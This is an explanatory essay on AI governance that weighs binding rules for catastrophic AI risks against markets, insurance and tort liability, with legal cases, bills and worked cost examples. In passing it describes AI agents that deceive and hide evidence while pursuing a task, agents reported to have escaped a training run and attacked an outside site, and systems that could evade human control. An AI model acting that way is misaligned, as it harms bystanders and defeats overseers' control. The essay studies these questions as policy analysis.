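# Binding rules for AI risks above capability thresholds, with markets and liability for the risks below them

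## What is being proposed, and who supports it?

AI governance is the body of law, contracts, technical standards and company policy that shapes how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate is about when governments should intervene. A government can set conditions that a developer must meet before training or releasing a system, or it can let the developer go ahead and make the developer pay for any resulting damage. Civil aviation, nuclear power and driving are subject to both methods. The dispute over AI is about which method should govern which risk.

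One proposal would divide AI risks by whether the harm can be repaired afterwards. Where it can't, a developer would have to satisfy a binding layer of mandatory rules, enforced by a public authority, before building or releasing the system. A market layer of contracts, competition, insurance and ordinary lawsuits would govern every other AI risk. The boundary would be a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability in a model at which the extra duties begin. A company whose models stay below it would need no special licence and face no compulsory tests, but it would be liable for the damage it did, like any other business.

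### The legal and economic terms

Ex ante regulation means rules that a company must meet before harm occurs. Legislators or an agency set safety standards, and officials monitor compliance and bring enforcement actions, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). A licensing regime is stricter, because the company must get permission before it acts. Ex post liability applies only after an injury, when the victim can sue and a court can make whoever caused the harm pay compensation. In the United States this is mostly tort law, which judges in the 50 states have built up case by case. Tort law already applies to AI developers, because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property.

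The two main standards of liability are negligence and strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues illustrate the difference with a company whose researchers, while testing a new model, prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. Under negligence, the owners of those machines can recover damages only if the company failed to take reasonable care, for example in how it sealed off the test. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it took reasonable care. American courts already apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas, but they hesitate to add to them. Negligence is therefore the likelier standard for AI, unless a legislature decides otherwise or courts classify AI systems as "products", which would bring them under product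 liability law, a mix of the two standards.

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it, such as smoke from a factory. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, treats the risks of frontier AI as externalities because training and releasing a powerful model creates risks for other people that the developer does not bear, including the risk of helping terrorists build a bioweapon.

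A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so laws define these companies by the computing power they use for training, their revenue, or both.

### Three cases, sorted

Bad tax advice from a bank's chatbot belongs in the market layer. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can draw on her pension without paying tax, and she loses money. She knows whose chatbot it was, and a payment can fully compensate her. The bank has contracts with her and with the model's supplier, and those contracts can settle who bears the loss. If the errors continue, customers leave and the bank's insurer raises its premium.

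The proposal needs to define irreversible harm more narrowly than everyday speech does, as harm that no later payment, repair or change of policy can undo. If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, deletes a client's database and there is no backup, the records may be gone for good, but a business can normally rebuild them or accept money for them. It could also have foreseen the risk and bargained over it by insisting on backups, limiting what the agent could touch, or buying insurance. This case therefore also belongs in the market layer, though less comfortably if the database held a hospital's medication records and a patient died. No payment undoes a death, yet courts deal with wrongful-death claims all the time, so the dividing line has to depend on scale as well as irreversibility. The AI company Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that sets numerical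 thresholds for scale. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

In the last case, which is the kind of risk the binding rules are meant for, a model gives a novice working help toward a pandemic pathogen. Almost every control that worked in the other two cases is missing. The victims never dealt with the developer, so no contract protects them. Competition does not protect them either, because the customer is the attacker and would prefer a less careful model. A court could order compensation, but only up to what the company owns, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the threat of damages beyond that sum gives the company no further financial reason to take care. Some courts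 might not order compensation at all, because the harm came through a criminal whose conduct a judge could find unforeseeable. A better rule passed the following year could not undo the pathogen's release.

One model could be involved in all three cases, so the proposal divides risks rather than models, and a frontier developer would be subject to both the binding rules and the system of markets and liability. This makes the proposal awkward to legislate, because a rule has to apply to a model or a company that an official can identify, while the reason for the rule is one particular thing the model might do.

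### Where the idea comes from

The proposal for binding rules above capability thresholds dates from 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with 24 authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, argued for special rules for frontier models only (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). It defined these as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its first example was a model that lets a non-expert design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons. The definition includes models that only might have such capabilities, because many of the proposed duties, such as risk assessment, apply before anyone knows what the model can do. The paper excluded narrow systems, even lethal ones such as a program that optimises the toxicity of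 compounds, arguing that more targeted laws suit those better.

Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for treating frontier models differently. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed; a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use; and models spread quickly, which lets people get round the safeguards. They therefore proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to government, and some means of compelling compliance, with licensing as one option. They thought self-regulation was a useful first step but would probably not be enough. As a starting point, they suggested identifying frontier models by whether they were trained with a very large amount of computation, but they conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

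Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) came closer to a two-layer scheme in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, first circulated in October 2023 and published in *Science* the following May. They wrote that developers should be liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. For exceptionally capable future systems, such as autonomous ones that could evade human control, they also wanted governments to be ready to license development, restrict what the systems may do in key social roles, and halt work when worrying capabilities appear. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached set capability milestones, and would relax if progress slowed. Developers would bear the burden of showing, through a structured case, that their plans kept the risk within acceptable limits. Small, predictable models and low-risk academic research would be spared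 undue bureaucracy.

Anderljung and colleagues called frontier regulation one part of a wider set of policies and also wanted urgent action on the risks of existing systems. Bengio and colleagues said much the same about misinformation and discrimination. Neither paper says that markets and lawsuits should handle everything else. That idea comes chiefly from the ordinary law of contract and tort, and from writers such as Krier, who in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* would let people bargain over everyday externalities while the state prohibits risks that have no price, such as man-made pandemics.

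### Present supporters

The fullest current proposal for binding rules comes from Anthropic, a company they would cover. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) limits the rules to biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. It covers these because the potential harm is severe, "difficult to reverse" and plausible in the near term. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Obeying the rules would not give developers immunity from lawsuits, so liability would apply to risks above the capability thresholds as well as those below them.

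In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company backed only disclosure requirements, because it feared that rules drafted too early would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He now wants testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft in the United States, with a government power to block or reverse a release. He changed his mind because of evidence, above all the hacking ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. In fields that AI speeds up, such as drug development, he worries more about regulators slowing progress than about their missing a risk. This resembles the thinking behind the market layer, though he is discussing drug approval, not chatbots.

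Support from a company that helped write the rules shows that at least one developer considers them acceptable, but it is weaker evidence that they are strict enough. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also calls for a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on it, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI's outside evaluator could not stop a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours regulation, objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

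### The rival positions

Van der Merwe and colleagues put regulation first, and would probably choose administrative rules if they could have only one instrument. They would use tort law as a stopgap until the rules arrive and as a supplement afterwards. They want regulation for irreversible harms and also for election interference, which seldom causes the bodily injury or property damage that a tort claim needs.

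Weil would instead rely mainly on strict liability, with punitive damages for accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, and use regulation to cover what liability misses. He argues that developers understand their systems better than any agency does, and will look for new precautions if they expect to pay for what goes wrong.

Another camp would have insurers supervise AI developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that developers carry large amounts of cover for specified catastrophic risks and be barred from buying it from a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. The paper calls the approach no panacea, since insurance is subject to the limits of the tort law behind it. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies.

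In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by competing private bodies that the government authorises. In return, developers would gain protection from tort claims over what users do with their models. Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough.

Advocates of prohibition think that testing and licensing are too permissive. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligence (AI that exceeds human-level intelligence). It also describes a seven-figure campaign by a group named Irreplaceable to halt all frontier development. An aviation-style test requires knowing what a safe system looks like, and nobody yet knows that for AI this powerful. AP also cites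 a September poll in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, but people who think so could favour almost any of these remedies.

Those at the other end want no AI-specific rules. They can argue that the general law already covers careless developers, and that officials know too little to write anything better. Among people in power, President Trump comes closest to this view. He has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP, and the accord he signed with six technology executives in September 2026 is voluntary. But his administration has not acted on this view consistently. In June, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. In Congress, members of both parties support compulsory rules for the most advanced models, according to the law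 firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The two-layer proposal combines ideas from several of these camps but differs from each. It conflicts with Weil's position on the pandemic pathogen, which he would still try to address through liability, and with that of van der Merwe and colleagues on election interference, unless someone can show that a stolen election cannot be corrected. Its supporters also have to argue, against the prohibitionists, that a developer could sometimes pass the test.

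### The four claims underneath

The proposal rests on four claims, and the evidence must support all four. One is that liability fails for some harms, which even some people who favor liability accept. A post from the Institute for Law & AI explains that developers have too little reason to prevent a harm if it is too large for any company to pay for and no smaller accidents come first as a warning. If this claim were wrong, the courts could handle all AI risks and the binding rules would be an unnecessary expense.

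The proposal also depends on some AI harms being irreversible. Anthropic's phrase "difficult to reverse" is weaker, which matters because a government can wait, watch and correct its mistakes if a harm is only difficult to reverse.

Anderljung and colleagues claimed in 2023 that voluntary restraint is insufficient. That was largely a prediction at the time, but developers have since published their own safety policies and had time to keep or break them, so the claim can now be judged by their record.

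Finally, someone must be able to set a workable capability threshold. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. Anthropic's framework for now sorts developers by computation and money, and leaves a threshold based on capabilities for later. This may be the most open to challenge of the four. Even if the other three were true, a legislature without a usable threshold would have to choose between regulating far too many models and missing the ones that matter.

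## How do markets and liability control the correctable risks?

Markets and courts reduce risks by making companies lose money when their AI systems cause harm. The injured person complains, switches to a competitor or sues, and the company loses customers or pays damages. It then changes the system, or its insurer raises the premium until it does. Other companies that hear of the case make the same change before they face claims themselves. The first victim gets compensation rather than protection, which is tolerable only if money can repair the harm.

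MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes a small case of this kind. Air Canada's customer service chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount later, and the airline refused to give him the discount. He took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online small-claims body. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision required no new rule about airline chatbots. It did not bind other courts, and the sum was trivial for an airline, but any company with a chatbot could now expect to be held responsible for what the chatbot promised customers.

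The threat of losing customers can restrain AI companies without a court ruling. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, accepts that people who use an AI system can switch to a competitor, demand compensation or stop using such systems, though this pressure weakens when they cannot detect the harm or would find it costly to switch. People who aren't customers have no business to withdraw, so this pressure doesn't protect someone who loses her savings because a stranger's AI agent sent her a fraudulent email.

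Contracts settle which company pays when an AI causes a loss. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. This makes sense when the customer is better placed to catch errors, for example by having staff check tax advice before it goes out. But when only the developer could have fixed the fault, the clause leaves the loss with a customer that can do little to prevent the next one.

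### Bargaining over harm

The economist Ronald Coase made the general argument for leaving such matters to the parties. Suppose a factory's smoke does $30,000 of damage a year to the laundry next door, and a filter would cost $20,000 a year. If the law lets the factory emit smoke, the laundry gains by paying for the filter. If the law gives the laundry a right to clean air, the factory buys the filter because that is cheaper than compensating the laundry. The factory ends up with a filter in both cases, and the law determines only who pays for it. If the filter cost $40,000 a year, the smoke would continue under either rule, but the factory would have to compensate the laundry if the laundry had a right to clean air.

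All this assumes that bargaining costs little. If the same $30,000 loss were spread over 10,000 households, each would lose $3 a year, far less than it would cost any of them to find the others, agree on a price and enforce the deal. These transaction costs, as economists call them, are the usual reason for having a government regulate smoke instead of waiting for the neighbours to negotiate.

Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, claims in a 2025 essay written in a personal capacity that AI agents could remove most of these costs. Each person would have an agent that had information about her preferences and negotiated for her continuously. If her child had asthma, the agent would quote a higher price for diesel trucks to enter her street, and a delivery company's agent would either pay the residents or choose another route. The agents of ten thousand residents could form a coalition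 against a polluting factory almost at once. Automated escrow, which holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed to do, would replace much of the enforcement work.

One homeowner could try to block a building project by naming an absurd price. Krier's answer is that the neighbours could pool their agents in a club. Each neighbour would privately tell the club the lowest sum he would accept, and the club would make the developer a single offer. Everyone would receive the same clearing price, so exaggerating would gain a neighbour nothing and might prevent the deal. Anyone who kept exaggerating could also be taxed on the value he claimed. Krier concedes that easier bargaining would not settle who should hold which rights to begin with, and that a poor farmer might sell his right to clean air simply because he needed cash. Krier leaves the initial allocation of rights to existing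 law and democratic politics.

These institutions are proposals and have not yet been tried. They also suit some AI harms much better than others. A bank and its supplier know each other and can bargain, with or without agents. But people cannot bargain in advance with a stranger's agent that will later take their savings, because neither side knows the other exists. Krier says bioterrorists are not market participants, so he makes the state responsible for risks that nobody can price, as well as for the courts that enforce bargains.

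### The negligence calculation

People who could not have bargained beforehand have to rely on tort law, and usually on negligence. Economists express its standard of reasonable care as a comparison of costs, following a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Let B be the cost of a precaution, L the size of the loss, and p₀ and p₁ the chances of that loss without the precaution and with it. Omitting the precaution is careless if

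B < (p₀ − p₁) × L.

Suppose a developer could spend $1 million on extra testing of an AI agent, and the testing would cut the chance of a $50 million harm from 5% to 1%. The expected harm would fall from $2.5 million to $500,000, a reduction of $2 million for half that cost. A developer that skips the testing is careless, and if skipping it leads to the harm, the developer owes the victims $50 million. If the same testing cut the chance only to 4%, it would reduce the expected harm by $500,000, which is less than the testing costs. A court applying the formula would excuse the developer for skipping it, and the victims would bear the loss.

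Strict liability would lead the developer to the same decision about testing. Without the tests, it expects to pay $2.5 million in damages; with them, it spends $1 million and expects to pay $500,000. The two rules differ in who bears the 1% risk that remains after testing. Suppose the agent would earn a profit of $300,000 after the cost of testing. Under negligence, the careful developer owes no damages, so it releases the agent even though the expected harm to other people is $500,000. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $200,000 by releasing the agent, so it holds the agent back or looks for a safer design.

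Weil prefers strict liability for this reason. Courts ask whether an SUV driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether a smaller car would have done. He expects them to be just as narrow with AI, checking whether the company used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built the system at all, given how little anyone knew about controlling it.

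*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), however, offers a qualified defence of negligence. A general-purpose model can benefit many people who pay the developer nothing, and negligence takes better account of those benefits than strict liability does. If the agent in the example also brought outsiders $1 million of benefit that the developer could not charge for, releasing it would be worthwhile for society as a whole, but strict liability would still deter the release. The choice between the two rules depends largely on whether a system does outsiders more good or more harm, which probably varies between systems.

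In real cases, the probabilities are seldom known. The injured person has to identify something the developer should have done and persuade a court that it would have prevented the injury, usually without seeing how the developer built the system. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides the evidence. The user could not have known, and if the victims cannot name a specific precaution that would have stopped the agent, which they may be unable to do, nobody has to compensate them.

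Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill this gap with a malfunction doctrine. A claimant could take her case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or plainly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect. He would also let people recover for economic and emotional injury when a model does something closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Weil helped design a more demanding measure, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. It would make the developer liable if the claimant showed that the conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Since some torts depend on a state of mind, a court could presume that the AI system had the intention the court would infer from the same conduct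 in a person, unless the developer rebutted this.

### When the AI is a product

Product liability depends on the condition of the product rather than the conduct of the company. American law recognises three main kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as one badly welded ladder in a good batch, and the maker is liable for it however careful it was. A design defect makes the whole product line unsafe, and claimants commonly have to show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible. The third kind is a failure to warn of a danger. Most claims about AI are likely to concern design or warnings, because customers generally use the same model and a fault is unlikely to affect only one customer's copy. A design claim involves much of the same calculation as negligence, since a court has to decide whether the alternative was worth its cost.

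Product liability applies only if the AI system counts as a product. Courts have traditionally treated advice and expression differently from goods, and a chatbot has features of both. Ramakrishnan thinks that product liability would be a poor main foundation even if courts settled that question. Its scope is limited when a developer uses a model internally, gives a few partners private access, releases it as open source or only stores its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). It also focuses on consumers, while many of the people a general-purpose model might hurt are bystanders.

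A recent incident shows why internal use matters. In *Panel*, Keith (2026) reports how legal and technical experts discussed OpenAI agents that got out onto the internet during a training run and attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models and datasets. Dickinson Wright notes that OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to a research model it used only internally. That would weaken a product claim from the start, and a negligence claim fits better. The panel asked whether OpenAI had isolated the training environment properly, monitored the agents and acted quickly enough once it knew. The speakers also thought liability would be harder to establish if several parties had modified an open-source model, or if a user had deliberately told an agent to do wrong.

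### The injury lawsuits

In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character Technologies, which runs an app of chatbot characters, and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* identifies the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, as the first to allege bodily injury from talking to an AI chatbot. The defendants asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the chatbot was a service and that its messages were protected speech. The court refused in 2025. It let the product claims proceed because they concerned alleged design defects, such as the lack of an age check or a way to report problems, rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed.

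UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* treats the ruling as part of a significant shift in how judges think about software. The gain for claimants is real but limited. When a court considers a motion to dismiss, it assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether the law would offer a remedy. Court filings in January 2026 showed that the two companies had agreed to settle the case, along with similar suits from other states, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or whether it had contributed to the boy's death.

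Other families have made similar claims. The law firm Anderson Kill groups *Garcia* with *Peralta v. Character Technologies* in Colorado and *Raine v. OpenAI* in California as the first suits to test whether AI software is a product. According to George Mason University slides on chatbot liability, seven suits in California state courts in 2025 alleged that OpenAI caused or contributed to users' suicides. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a federal case begun in New York in 2026, a woman alleges that a chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. Her claims include negligence, public nuisance and strict liability for defective design. Stone (2026), in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, notes that she sued only the tool's maker, not its users. The case could therefore test how far a developer is liable for what its users choose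 to do.

Developers seem to respond to lawsuits before any verdict. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued. The following month, Character Technologies announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Both companies were also under pressure from politicians and the press, so the lawsuits weren't the only cause. Still, this is roughly the adjustment that the theory predicts, and it came within a year or so of the *Garcia* complaint. It also came after several deaths, which makes it hard to call these harms correctable. The proposal leaves them to the courts only because of their scale, since each case affects one family and a developer can fix the product before many more people suffer.

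The last step, in which other companies learn from the case, is less reliable. A settlement ends the public search for what went wrong. Ramakrishnan adds that the prospect of being sued gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, since their findings could become evidence against them. He considers this especially worrying in AI because society depends so heavily on developers to discover the risks. He thinks no change to the liability rules could adequately fix the problem, and concludes that regulators or neutral experts must check developers' safety work in advance.

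### Insurance for ordinary AI losses

Most businesses deal with liability through their insurers, who have a financial reason to reduce harm: an insurer that prevents a claim keeps the premium and avoids the payout. According to Trout, who works for an AI insurer, insurers can require clients to meet a safety standard before covering them, charge careless clients more, inspect them, and refuse to pay if they break the policy's terms. Cyber insurers once relied on long annual questionnaires. They now scan their clients' systems continuously and have converged on requirements such as multi-factor authentication.

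The standard worry about insurance is moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else will pay for the consequences. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two academics who study insurance, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that encourage safety. Trout replies that insurance tends to help where people already had too little incentive to take care. A homeowner who fireproofs her house also protects her neighbours and receives nothing for it, but an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every fireproofed house. He also cites American workplaces. In the 1910s, the law made employers clearly liable for injuries. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Better technology contributed to that fall, so we can't tell from it how much the insurers achieved.

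The market for AI cover is young, and established insurers are partly retreating from it. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. Such an exclusion ends "silent cover", where a policy pays for an AI loss only because it doesn't mention AI. The business then has to bear the risk itself or buy a dedicated policy. Trout names his employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, along with Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch among the start-ups competing to help price the risk or provide dedicated cover. In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy, developed by Armilla, that covers a business's losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Young AI companies have a commercial reason to buy insurance, because proof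 of cover reassures corporate customers who can't judge the technology for themselves.

Insurers have little history from which to price these policies. Trout sees this as a lesser problem because an insurer can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. He is more concerned that the technology is changing so fast that last year's losses may not predict next year's. Even then, he argues, a crude premium based on a company's size and how widely it deploys AI would charge the company more as it took on more risk, although it would not distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

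Insurers can also save money by weakening the claim instead of preventing the harm. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client that had been attacked, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. He thinks only legislation can fix this, by requiring disclosure and clarifying who is liable. Separately, insurers won't sell enough cover for catastrophes.

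### New liability laws

Europe has gone furthest in writing AI into its liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, requires member states to have new national rules in place by 9 December 2026, which will apply to products that companies put on the market after that date. The directive counts software as a product, including cloud-based AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

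Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they did not use professionally. The family of a patient who died after a medical AI system failed could claim. The bank customer who paid unexpected tax on her pension could not, because her loss was purely financial, and neither could the company whose client database an agent deleted. The customer and the company would have to rely on contract or national negligence law.

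A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for carelessness. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what an AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims based on fault therefore still fall under 27 different national laws.

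In the United States, the Trump administration now favours lawsuits over regulation as the way to keep AI safe, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), although experts say that American law may not cover agents that go rogue. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflicts over who pays. The administration has also tried to narrow liability. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) reports that the administration's March 2026 policy framework recommended that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. The two positions are compatible if developers are liable for what their agents do unprompted and users are liable for their own crimes, but victims would then get nothing when the user has no money or cannot be identified.

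Democrats want to widen liability. On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts circulated a draft "CLAIM Act". *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Contracts and competition leave these third parties unprotected. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) notes that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks the same day. Together, the two plans resemble the two-layer proposal, though the CLAIM Act is only a draft. Its prospects have since improved. *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026), relaying Reuters, reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and count company liability among their priorities.

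Two bipartisan Senate bills would answer some of the questions that the courts have left open. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals sue in federal court within four years, as Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains. A deployer, a business that uses someone else's system, could often have the claim against it dismissed if the developer was available and solvent. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* adds that contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, including those between a developer and a deployer. That could include a "solely responsible" clause.

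Hawley's other bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, deals with hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or had reason to know of an agent's hacking abilities and failed to install reasonable safeguards. The bill would increase the penalties for negligence, but a court would still have to decide what was reasonable.

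### Are courts competent to do this?

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, thinks it is too early to rely on courts and states to control these risks. As Weil restates his case, judges and state governments lack the technical expertise and capacity to enforce liability consistently. Norms about the proper use of AI are still forming, so courts have no settled standard of reasonable conduct to apply. Companies would also face different rules in different states, which would slow innovation and hurt small developers most. Frazier therefore supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

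In a reply republished by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil argues that the need for expertise is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. A regulator has to decide in advance how dangerous a technology is and which precautions are worth their cost, although experts disagree profoundly about both. A court can wait until somebody is hurt and then value the actual injury, leaving the developer, which understands its system best, to work out how to avoid the next one. Weil also observes that the basic elements of negligence are much the same in every state. Strict liability would leave even less room for variation, because it contains no list of precautions for states to disagree about. He accepts that there is a case for a single federal liability rule, but not for a moratorium that would remove the state rules without replacing them.

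This is more convincing for strict liability than for negligence, which is the likelier standard in most cases. In a negligence case, an expert has to tell the jury, for example, that better testing would have cut the risk from 5% to 1%, and juries in two states could easily believe different experts. State legislatures are also less uniform than the common law. MultiState reports that some propose to make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others offer protection to companies that follow recognised risk management practices. Frazier is probably right to expect inconsistency, but this is a weaker objection to markets and liability than to the binding rules. Courts have long handled medicine and aviation by hearing expert witnesses and correcting errors on appeal, and when money can repair the harm, a mistaken judgment puts the financial loss on the wrong party.

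## Why does liability weaken as harms grow, and can it be repaired?

A court can make a company pay only what it owns. This limit doesn't matter for a bereavement fare or a deleted database, but if the harm runs to trillions of dollars, it leaves the victims with most of the loss and the company with too little reason to prevent the harm.

### Four considerations

Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, how likely the injurer is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He thought governments had on the whole chosen sensibly by leaving the typical tort mainly to the courts and regulating activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. The two-layer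 proposal would draw a similar line within a single industry.

One argument for liability is that a developer usually understands its own system better than an agency does. But an intelligence service may know more than any developer about which groups are trying to make a pathogen. Liability also depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk, which may be badly wrong. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a version of the winner's curse, the tendency of an auction's winner to be the bidder who most overvalued the prize. If five developers each estimate the danger of releasing similar models, the one with the lowest estimate is likely to release first. The threat of damages barely affects that developer, because it doesn't expect to owe any.

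Liability weakens when harms exceed what a developer can pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. A very rich developer might survive having to pay the first amount, but no developer could pay the second.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit also weakens liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login. She may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was. After a man-made pandemic, investigators would have to find the attacker, recover his exchanges with the model, and show that he could not have caused the pandemic without it. Many of the victims would live in other countries. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded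 Law*, describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but even with one victim and a known defendant, it raised the questions of which country's courts should hear it and which country's law applied.

Liability normally costs less to administer than regulation, because trials happen only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to inspect careful and careless parties alike. A later survey by Shavell counts legal services, litigants' time and the running of the courts as administrative costs of liability. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so supervising them would cost little compared with the harm at stake. Litigation after a catastrophe could also last for decades. The final lawsuit over the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant ended in 2003,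 according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay the full damages a court could award. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and its next model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. A precaution that halved the chance would save society $5 billion in expectation, so it would be worth buying for $1 billion. But the developer can lose no more than $500 billion, so its own expected loss is $500 million. Halving the chance would save it only $250 million, so it rejects the $1 billion precaution.

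In the notation of the negligence formula, with A for the developer's assets, a developer that pays for every accident buys a precaution only if

B < (p₀ − p₁) × (L or A, whichever is smaller).

Once the loss exceeds the assets, further harm does not increase the right-hand side. The table shows the value of halving a 1 in 1,000 risk.

| Size of the harm | Value to society | Value to the developer |
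|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $500 billion | $250 million | $250 million |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $250 million |
| $10 trillion | $5 billion | $250 million |
| $100 trillion | $50 billion | $250 million |

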